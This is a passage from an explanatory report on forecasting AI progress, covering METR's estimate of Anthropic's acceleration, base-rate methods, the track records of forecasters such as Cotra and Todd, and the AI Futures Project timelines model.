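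Outsiders can't check most of the case for the 80% because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information from the report, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the removed material was commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. METR acknowledges that, because of the removals, the public has to trust its judgment more than is ideal. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team. Several forecasters nevertheless brought their dates forward after the report.

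#### Other explanations for the acceleration

The 1.9 figure compares two periods, so it also depends on the earlier one. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was a quarter below normal, the recent rate is only 1.4 times normal. Naam similarly argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies. A company that is catching up can improve faster than the frontier without making the frontier advance any faster.

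OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. Its internal version of the ECI rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, iXBT reports, which is 1.2 times the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the frontier since late 2024. The comparison is rough because the two numbers come from different versions of the index and overlapping periods, but Anthropic's 1.9 may not apply to the best systems across all companies.

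Imas and Garicano's rival explanation is that faster growth in spending and other inputs accounts for much of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, which is only one of the inputs. A company can also spend more on researchers, experiments, data and the agents themselves. Spending on agents fits both explanations, since it is part of the growth in spending and also pays for AI's contribution to research.

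OpenAI ran into the same difficulty with its own records. The number of experiments per researcher reached a new high in August 2026 as its staff used Codex more, but the computing power available to them had also grown a lot. Records from a company whose spending levelled off while its agents kept improving would make it easier to tell the two explanations apart.

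## Expert forecasts, base rates and how past predictions fared

Forecasters can turn test trends, experiments and workplace records into a probability by counting how often something similar happened in the past. They can also ask people who follow the field, after checking how accurate those people's earlier forecasts were. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems mostly improved faster than past cases implied or most experts predicted.

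### Counting past cases

To use a base rate, a forecaster chooses comparable past cases, counts how often the event happened in them, and adjusts the result for how the new case differs.

With few cases, the plain frequency is too extreme. If something happened three times out of three, the frequency is 100%, though nobody should be certain of a fourth. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace avoids this. Assume that before any counting, every underlying chance $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After $s$ successes in $n$ cases, the chance of a success next time is

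$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\cdot p^s(1-p)^{n-s}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^s(1-p)^{n-s}\,dp}=\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

Suppose the best time horizon at least doubled in 9 of the past 10 half-years (illustrative counts). The chance that it does so in the next one is (9+1)/(10+2), or about 83%. The chance that it does so in both of the next two is 10/12 × 11/13, or about 71%, because a first success raises the estimate for the second.

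In METR's published figures, the best 50% horizon was about 2 hours in mid-2025, 6 at the end of that year, 16 in mid-2026 and 40 in November 2026. It more than doubled in all three half-years, so Laplace's rule gives a 4/5, or 80%, chance that it will do so again in the next. Including earlier half-years would probably lower this estimate, because at the 196-day doubling time that METR measured from 2019 onward, a horizon grows only 1.9-fold in half a year.

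The rule assumes independent cases with a constant probability. METR's half-years don't quite fit that, because each figure in the middle of the series counts twice. If 16 hours was an overestimate, the first half of 2026 looks better than it was and the second half looks worse.

The count also depends on the version of the test. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares seven systems that METR measured on both versions of its suite. On a logarithmic scale, gains on version 1.1 were about 1.2 times as large as on version 1 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). At that ratio, a system that improved 1.8-fold on version 1 would have doubled on version 1.1, so a half-year could change from a miss to a hit with no change in the AI. Costa concludes that a dated forecast is a claim about one version of a measuring system.

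Forecasts are easiest to adjust as odds. An 80% chance of a doubling within six months is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose a forecaster learns that a chip shortage has delayed the next models, and thinks such delays are half as common in six-month periods with a doubling as in those without one. The odds halve to 2 to 1, or 67%.

### Choosing the class

The choice of class can matter more than the counting. Suppose someone asks whether the best score on a certain coding benchmark will rise by at least 10 points in the next six months. Three classes of past cases give very different answers:

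- *Doublings of the time horizon.* At METR's usual slope, one doubling lifts a 50% score to about 65%, which is enough. The chance is about 80%.
- *Time from release to saturation.* Akhtar and colleagues found that 43% of benchmarks under two years old were already highly saturated. If those have no 10 points left to gain, the chance can't be much above 57%.
- *Gains after a harness release.* One study held the model fixed and found no significant improvement across 35 consecutive releases of a harness. If that means 34 steps without a gain, the chance is 1/36, or about 3%.

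The last class is the wrong one if companies release new models within the six months, because all its cases kept the old model. The forecaster no longer needs the saturation class after looking up the current score. If the score is 92%, doubling the horizon would raise it to about 95%, and a 10-point gain is impossible. If it is 50%, saturation isn't a concern yet.

A narrower reference class usually resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer cases. Facts that anyone can look up, such as the current score or whether a new model is due, justify narrowing the class better than a feeling that the new case is different.

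### When a new kind of tool arrives

Counting past cases works badly when the next case involves something they lacked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that extending a trend assumes continuity and can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau. The data of Ho and colleagues show such a break in the trend when reasoning models arrived in the autumn of 2024.

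A forecaster can estimate the chance of a break in the trend from how often breaks have happened before. If reasoning models were the only large break in the seven years from 2019 to 2025, Laplace's rule gives a 2/9, or 22%, chance of another in a given year. If a break doubles that year's gain, the most likely outcome is still the old trend, but the forecast should include about a one-in-five chance of roughly twice the usual gain.

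After a break, the old cases still carry some information, and the forecaster can give each of them a weight $w$ below 1:

$$\frac{ws+1}{wn+2}$$

If a company releases a harness that divides a project among a thousand agents, a forecaster might count each of the 34 steps without a gain as a tenth of a case, because they came from routine updates. The chance of a gain is then 1/(3.4+2), or 19%, instead of 3%. If the first three trials of the new harness all show gains, and these count in full, the chance rises to 4/8.4, or 48%. The weight of a tenth is a guess, but stating it lets others dispute it.

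### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for long-range AI forecasts, published predictions for the end of the year. The longest time horizon METR had reported by then was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra's median forecast for December 31 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours.

Within weeks METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In a follow-up on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, who had joined METR by then, called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally. The stronger evidence was that Opus 4.6 had, at least some of the time, solved 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, with ten months of progress still to come.

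The follow-up also gave a reason why horizons might start to grow faster than exponentially. Several people cannot usefully share the debugging of one failing test, but they can divide a month-long project fairly well, and a project of several years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, and other agents could divide up the work and keep the records, the length of project they could finish might have no clear limit. Cotra expected this to work only partly, since planning a six-month project precisely enough that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months.

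In November METR estimated GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about 40 hours, the top of Cotra's January range. Her January median was 0.7 doublings too low, closer than the revised guess, which was 1.3 doublings too high. This comparison isn't final, because METR used a new task suite and the year has a few weeks left.

Simple extrapolation shows where the two forecasts came from. Starting with Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the doubling times that METR estimated on version 1.1 lead to these horizons at the end of 2026:

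| Trend fitted to models from | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 20 hours |
| 2023 onward | 131 days | 40 hours |
| 2024 onward | 89 days | 110 hours |

Cotra's first forecast was just above the slowest trend, which had looked like the safer choice, and the revised forecast was close to the fastest. The middle trend was about right.

Cotra also gave a 10% chance to nearly full automation of AI research by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. Cotra kept this estimate at 10% in the follow-up, despite hearing from other forecasters that it was too high.

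Cotra named five tasks that she thought AI probably still couldn't do by December, and expected to be wrong about one of them. One of the five was writing, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI agents, to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that carry a million-dollar reward. Todd (2026) writes in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds more open problems by October.

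### Greenblatt's forecasts

According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research expected AI to speed up AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR put the pace at about twice the earlier rate.

These figures aren't quite comparable, because METR's include causes other than AI. If AI accounts for around 80% of the acceleration, as METR estimated, AI alone multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2, the pace without AI). That is well above Greenblatt's range. But METR also wouldn't be surprised by an overall figure of 1.3, in which case AI's factor would be about 1.2 and Greenblatt would be right. METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either.

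Greenblatt's longer-range forecasts also changed. An earlier Redwood Research post, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, gave about a 6% chance that Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 would come true. In April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%, and described these guesses as unstable.

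The April post also predicted a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. This is compatible with Cotra's forecast of 100 hours, which was for METR's tasks. Those tasks leave more for the agent to work out, and Cotra thought that agents could already do more than 100 hours of human work on extremely well-specified ones.

### Panels and tournaments

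A single forecaster can be lucky, so the record of groups is more informative. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 people, some of them experts on particular risks and others "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on earlier questions. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Those questions covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI.

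A survey by the group AI Digest asked 421 people about AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results:

| Measure | Value at time of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (a strong human solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, bug fixing | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
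| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

In log-odds, the median forecast was about right on FrontierMath, 1.0 too low on Cybench, 0.6 too low on OSWorld and 0.5 too high on SWE-bench Verified. The respondents weren't typical, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and most had come to the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts.

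The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a broader panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. A 60% chance over 15 years is equivalent to a constant yearly chance of about 6%, and the event happened within a year. The median answer in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, was about 2054.

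Todd, a member of the panel, has scored some of its other questions. Most people expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. On FrontierMath, Todd predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, also well above average, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

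Todd blames two mistakes for the low numbers. In early 2025, nobody could tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a point halfway between the fast and slow trends. Todd also thought in percentage points, although at the bottom of a benchmark's range, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Another reason for the forecast of a 7% chance that a Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2027 was that Todd expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and new discoveries. Forecasters who extrapolate from one type of task to another have to guess the size of such gaps, and can overestimate or underestimate them.

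In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did better, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Expecting what the company heads predicted for the next six months to arrive in six to 18 months would have worked well. The ranking conflicts with the 2022 tournament's finding of parity, but the questions differ, and Todd chose which ones to discuss.

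Surveys are also sensitive to wording. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first account of the panel because of a mistake about how it had framed one question, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. That question partly asked people to predict what others would judge, rather than what they themselves believed.

In 2026 the Institute announced that several AI models had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, the company behind the superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, so models that improve every few months are being compared with a fixed human baseline.

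### Whether forecasters underrate tests and overrate effects

These records only partly support the common view that forecasters underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how much AI changes the world. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, for example, has written that models become more impressive at the rate that people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate that people with long timelines predict.

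The first half holds for the broad panel, but the AI Digest group's forecasts were too low on two benchmarks, too high on one and about right on two. Cotra, who came third among the 421, forecast too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath.

Several forecasts of AI revenue and use were too low. Revenue came out at almost twice the AI Digest group's median forecast. Even with a better starting figure, extending the usual growth of two to three times a year would have given at most about $19 billion, which was still too low because revenue grew 4.8-fold. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. The AI Digest group gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise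 its risk rating for biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did.

Some forecasts overestimated AI's progress or effects. The AI Digest group expected public concern about technology to be about three times as high as it was. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* that this came true at Anthropic but not in general. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. Most forecasters correctly expected little change in GDP and employment by now.

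The forecasts fit a narrower pattern better. They were too high where the outcome depended on many people changing their habits or opinions, and too low where customers could simply start paying. This pattern is based on a handful of questions. Revenue also measures what people pay for AI, which can grow before the work they do with it improves.

### Back-tests of simple extrapolation

A back-test fits a trend to data up to a past date and compares its predictions with what came later. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, back-tested the trend in METR's time horizons by fitting a line to the leading models released before February 2025, when coding agents arrived. All eight leading models since then had longer horizons than the line predicted, and the median horizon was 3.6 times the prediction. That is almost two doublings, or about eight months of progress at the recent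 pace.

All eight predictions missed, but this is weaker evidence than eight independent misses would be. Once the pace had increased, every later model was bound to land above the old line. The test shows that the slope changed around that time, but not whether the new slope will last.

Malo and colleagues also predicted when models would reach a 40-hour horizon. Their fit to models from 2023 through April 2026 has a doubling time of 129 days (95% interval 102 to 154) and reaches that level around December 2026. Their fit from 2019 onward reaches it in November 2027. METR's November estimate for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is about 40 hours, so the first date was roughly three months too late and the second 14 months too late. The change of suite adds some uncertainty to both of these gaps.

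Other back-tested forecasts also underestimated progress. The one-year forecast by Ho and colleagues was slightly low, and the plateau that Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted to 2025 data did not appear.

Adding extra acceleration to the next forecast to correct for these misses would count the same evidence twice, unless the forecaster has a separate reason to expect the pace to increase further. The misses share one cause, the faster pace since 2024, and a line fitted to recent models already includes it.

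### The spread of views in late 2026

Many forecasters revised their dates in the autumn of 2026. Croxton reports a revision by Sentinel, a forecasting group, in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026). Patel explained another revision in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Two weeks later, he hosted Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

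| Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier view | View in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | 2031 | About 2028 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | At least most of a decade away | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Several decades away | Median of 2040 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion that leads to AI better than any human expert before 2029 | | About 20% |
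| Kokotajlo | The same | | Above 50% |

Averaging the dates would make no sense because they refer to different milestones. Full automation, for example, includes physical work, and an AI could still lag at that long after becoming the best researcher in every field.

Croxton and Patel both point to AI speeding up research, which could become a runaway loop. AI advanced very quickly in areas where a computer can check the answer, above all mathematics, and Patel thinks much of AI research is similar. METR's assessment of Anthropic was further evidence. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still holds that current models can't take over white-collar work, because they don't learn on the job as people do.

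Erdil accepts much of the same evidence but interprets it differently. Epoch AI uses Erdil as an example of someone whose long timelines could come from doubting that benchmarks measure progress towards full automation. On that view, a record year for benchmarks is only a small reason to shorten those timelines. Lambert (2026) makes a related distinction in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. Lambert expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering that AI research needs, which will make experiments much easier to run, but doesn't think this will change the nature of the models.

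The forecasters who revised their timelines were not fully independent of one another. METR's report was an important source for Patel and the biggest single source for Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose median forecast for an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers moved from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of these revisions but worries that some people are overreacting, and asks why a few points on one company's graph should have changed their forecasts so much. When several forecasters cite the same report, and its most informative evidence isn't public, their agreement is only slightly stronger evidence than a single forecast.

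Erdil and Kokotajlo thought their difference was not huge. Erdil's odds of an explosion are 1 to 4 and Kokotajlo's are at least 1 to 1, so evidence four times as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one that isn't would bring Erdil to 50%. The result would be a weak test of who forecasts better, because 2029 arriving without an explosion is only 1.6 times as likely on Erdil's number as on a 50% forecast. Their predictions for 2027 will provide a stronger and earlier test. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on the video-game store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

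## Scenarios and models of AI development

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about what drives AI progress and whether that progress speeds up further progress. Base rates help little, because no earlier industry had products that did its research. Forecasters can still work out what each view predicts, either as a story (a scenario) or as equations (a model), and then see which predictions are closer to what happens.

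### How scenario planning works

A scenario is a consistent account of what would follow if a few uncertain things turned out a particular way, whereas a prediction states that something will happen or how likely it is. For example, "If spending on AI stops growing in 2027, time horizons will double only every seven months" can be a useful scenario even if spending keeps growing.

To build scenarios, a planner lists what could change the outcome, keeps the few items that are both important and uncertain, and picks two or three possible values for each. The planner then drops the combinations that can't occur and writes out a handful of the rest. For each scenario, the planner also lists early signs, which are observations that would be common if that future were coming and rare otherwise. This is enough for planners who only want to be ready for every case. A forecast also needs probabilities,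 and its scenarios must cover nearly everything that could happen without overlapping.

Adding detail makes a scenario more vivid but less likely. A scenario with five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has a 33% chance of happening in full. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to *AI 2027* on these grounds in 2025, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, calling it conceivable but far less likely than some other future. This objection applies to every detailed scenario, and it doesn't show that the mechanism in the scenario is wrong.

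### Four uncertainties about the frontier

The evidence so far suggests four uncertainties for a forecast of the capability frontier.

| Uncertainty | Slow case | Fast case | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of model gains | Time horizons double every seven months or more | They keep doubling every three to four months | METR's next estimates |
| Gains from harnesses and tools | Routine updates add little | A new harness lets many agents share one long project | An old model's score in a new harness |
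| Growth of budgets | Spending per user levels off | Spending keeps doubling within months | Daily agent costs, such as OpenAI's |
| Whether success can be checked quickly | Gains stay concentrated in code and mathematics | Models also improve at work that people must judge | Later results on METR's two judged tasks |

Two values for each uncertainty give 16 combinations, but the uncertainties are linked. Companies would hardly keep multiplying their budgets for years if neither models nor harnesses improved. Three broad scenarios cover most of what is left:

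- *Fast everywhere.* Models keep their recent pace, budgets grow, and developers learn to train models on work that needs judgment.
- *Fast where checkable.* The pace continues in code and mathematics, and other work falls further behind.
- *Slowdown.* Spending levels off and the doubling time lengthens.

Suppose the event to forecast is that, by the end of 2027, a public AI system completes at least half of a fixed set of month-long software projects, with the projects' maintainers as judges. The recent trend on METR's tasks reaches a working month in mid-2027, but maintainers are stricter than automatic tests. A forecaster might choose these illustrative numbers:

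| Scenario | Probability of the scenario | Chance of the event in it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast everywhere | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| Fast where checkable | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Slowdown | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Total | 100% | | 49% |

The calculation shows where a disagreement lies. Someone who moves ten points of probability from "fast everywhere" to "slowdown" gets 43%.

Early signs then change the probabilities of the scenarios. Suppose the chance that maintainers accept many more AI-written patches by spring is 80% in "fast everywhere", 40% in "fast where checkable" and 10% in "slowdown". If they do, the three scenarios have probabilities of 74%, 22% and 4%, and the chance of the event rises to 61%. If they don't, the chance of the event falls to 35%.

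Some of the best evidence for forecasting AI progress is visible only inside AI companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing three figures. The share of a company's AI research done by AI and the way the company divides its computing power would both help with forecasting. The third figure concerns how well people oversee AI agents.

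### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, the non-profit group behind *AI 2027*, turns one such story into equations. Its four-step model simulates many futures with different values for the uncertain quantities and counts how often each milestone arrives by each date.

**Inputs.** The model projects the leading company's computing power and number of human researchers. *Effective compute* is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so doubling either one doubles effective compute.

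**From time horizons to coding.** The original version fitted METR's time horizons to effective compute and extended the curve to an Automated Coder, an AI so good at coding that the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder requires. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this a huge weakness and say that perhaps no finite horizon is enough. The shape of the curve matters just as much. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's settings made each doubling of the time horizon easier than the last. Switching to a plain exponential delayed the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

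In August 2026 the group therefore added other routes to the same milestone, including one from coding uplift. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, so an uplift of 1 means no help. If $U-1$ doubles every $d$ months, the time until an Automated Coder is

$$t=d\,\log_2\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_{now}-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Reaching the required uplift takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The present uplift is uncertain, though. With 1.04, the low end of METR's results with developers and roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, the same formula gives spring 2030. With the uplift of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported and a doubling time of 3.5 months, it gives spring 2027.

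**From coding to research.** Automated coding lets a company prepare experiments faster, but it still needs chips to run them. The model therefore includes *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results, which improves as effective compute grows. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

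**Feedback.** Better research makes training methods more efficient, which raises effective compute and so improves the AI's coding and research taste. The improved AI then speeds up research further. But good ideas also become harder to find, which slows research. Suppose the speedup from AI takes six months to double for the first time, and each later doubling takes $b$ times as long as the last, where $b$ depends on which effect is stronger. With $b=0.7$, ten doublings take 19 months, and any number of doublings takes less than 20. With $b=1.2$, ten doublings take 13 years.

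*AI 2027* used roughly the first value. In the December 2025 version of the model, the median simulation had the second value when only taste improved, while 38% of simulations had increasingly fast doublings. Growth in chips and coding ability speeds up progress in either case. In the August version, the company also had to spend time on training before it could benefit from a new method, which lowered the chance of the fastest outcomes.

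No experiment has measured $b$, so the model's later dates depend on guesses about its value. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) shows how much the model's structure affects the forecast. It simplifies the same model, makes deliberately cautious assumptions, and has compute growing and methods improving at their current rates. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032.

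### The November 2026 update

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August his median was November 2027.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026) that they all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest dates, had previously given the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

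The group's biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which implied that AI was making the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The group then estimated in several ways when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
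| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra speedup that comes with each point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The estimates are close together but not independent, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic. A flaw in that data would shift several dates at once.

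The February date needs particular care. When an event occurs that a model gave a 4% chance, the world may be following one of the model's faster scenarios, the model may be wrong, or the measurement may be wrong. Keeping only the matching simulations accounts for just the first explanation. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2, which is far less remarkable. When the group kept only simulations that also had a speedup of 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

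Lifland and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. They published quickly, and they warn that the modeling may contain errors and that staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. They had only preliminary ideas about why the August model had failed, but they thought any mistake was very unlikely to overturn the main conclusion. Outsiders still can't check the central evidence. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Cotra says the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

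How much to shorten a forecast therefore depends on how much one trusts METR's figure. Someone might think the figure has a 50% chance of being about right, and that the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is 80% if it is and 15% if it isn't. Their overall chance would be 47.5%. Mowshowitz, who found METR's result unsurprising, also puts the chance somewhat below 50%.

### *AI 2027* and what happened

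*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain month by month. Kokotajlo and the other authors chose 2027 as a plausible year. Dnes.bg's *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that they already expected later dates when they published the scenario. Some of its predictions for specific dates can now be checked.

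| Date in the scenario | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents score 85% on SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% at the end of 2025 |
| Mid-2025 | AI agents score 65% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use | 72.6% at the end of 2025 |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain has trained a model with $10^{27}$ operations | Anthropic used fewer than $10^{26}$ for most of its 2026 models |
| Early 2026 | AI makes OpenBrain's progress in training methods 50% faster | METR's assessment implies that AI sped up Anthropic's overall progress 1.7-fold by October |
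| Late 2026 | AI completes software tasks that take people months | About 40 hours at 50% success on METR's November suite |
| 2027 | Superhuman coder in March, superhuman AI researcher by September, superintelligence by the end of the year | Not yet due |

Progress on benchmarks and task lengths has been slower than the scenario predicted. In August the group estimated that events were moving 70–90% as fast as the scenario, up from the 65% it had first calculated for 2025. Naam finds that the scenario overstated task lengths more than a hundredfold for workplace tasks. But the speedup of research is five months ahead of the scenario, according to the November update.

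METR's figure may be too high. Or the scenario may have assumed the wrong link between time horizons and the pace of AI research, because people who supervise AI agents closely can get a lot of help from systems that couldn't finish a month-long project alone. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists them. If the assumed link is wrong, a forecaster can't infer either from the other.

### The case for slower futures

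Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known argument for slower change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate three processes: inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organizations to change how they work. The last is usually the slowest. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and work around them.

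On this view, people introduce AI slowly where mistakes can do serious harm, and with good reason. For example, the medical software company Epic sold a tool for detecting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests. When researchers checked it at a hospital, it missed two-thirds of the cases.

Slow adoption doesn't limit what the best system can do in a test, so it need not change a forecast of benchmark scores alone. It matters more for work that a system can learn to do well only by practicing in a real environment. Makers of self-driving cars, for instance, couldn't release unreliable cars everywhere to collect data, so they had to expand in small steps. If managing a project or running a laboratory also requires such practice, systems will become more reliable at it as fast as institutions let them practice.

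The records from 2026 partly support them. Agents' success on two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI doubled in seven months, but the length of task they completed 80% of the time barely changed. In the Dnes.bg article, Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, similarly expects real-world inertia to delay any complete social change. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) claims that even if all AI progress stopped now, institutions would need more than a decade to absorb existing systems.

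Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest for AI research, where the AI Futures Project's model begins. AI companies are adopting AI for their own research, they set their own rules for using it, and much of the work is code that a computer can test. A feedback loop inside a few companies wouldn't have to wait for hospitals or courts to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a loop would go far without knowledge gained from using AI in the world.

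*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written jointly by proponents of both views in late 2025, reports that they agree on two points. AI will behave like a normal technology until strong artificial general intelligence exists, and it would stop doing so if companies built and deployed such a system soon. The two sides still disagree about how soon it could exist. Evidence on whether agents come to succeed at least 90% of the time at research work that no program can score would help resolve this.

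### Scenarios from public bodies

Governments have mostly used scenarios to prepare for several futures rather than to forecast one. In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for 2030, including one in which AI falls short of expectations. It built them from five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how countries cooperate.

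The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, considered only the pace of progress. *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) describes futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and treats all four as plausible. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by independent experts with the backing of about 30 governments, likewise treats slower, steady and faster progress as possible up to 2030.

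These reports are useful for checking whether a law would work across very different futures, but they don't include probabilities, so nobody can score them. Readers also have to decide when events have ruled out a scenario. For example, AI software capabilities can no longer stall at their late 2025 level, because the best time horizon on METR's tests rose from about 5 hours to about 40 during 2026.

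### Forecasting from compute and other inputs

The AI Futures Project's first step, projecting inputs, can also serve as a forecast without the feedback that follows. Ho and colleagues estimated that a model's capability rises by about 0.168 units for each unit in the natural logarithm of effective compute. Their figures imply that frontier training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, while better methods were worth another sixfold. Together these multiply effective compute by 27, and the yearly gain is

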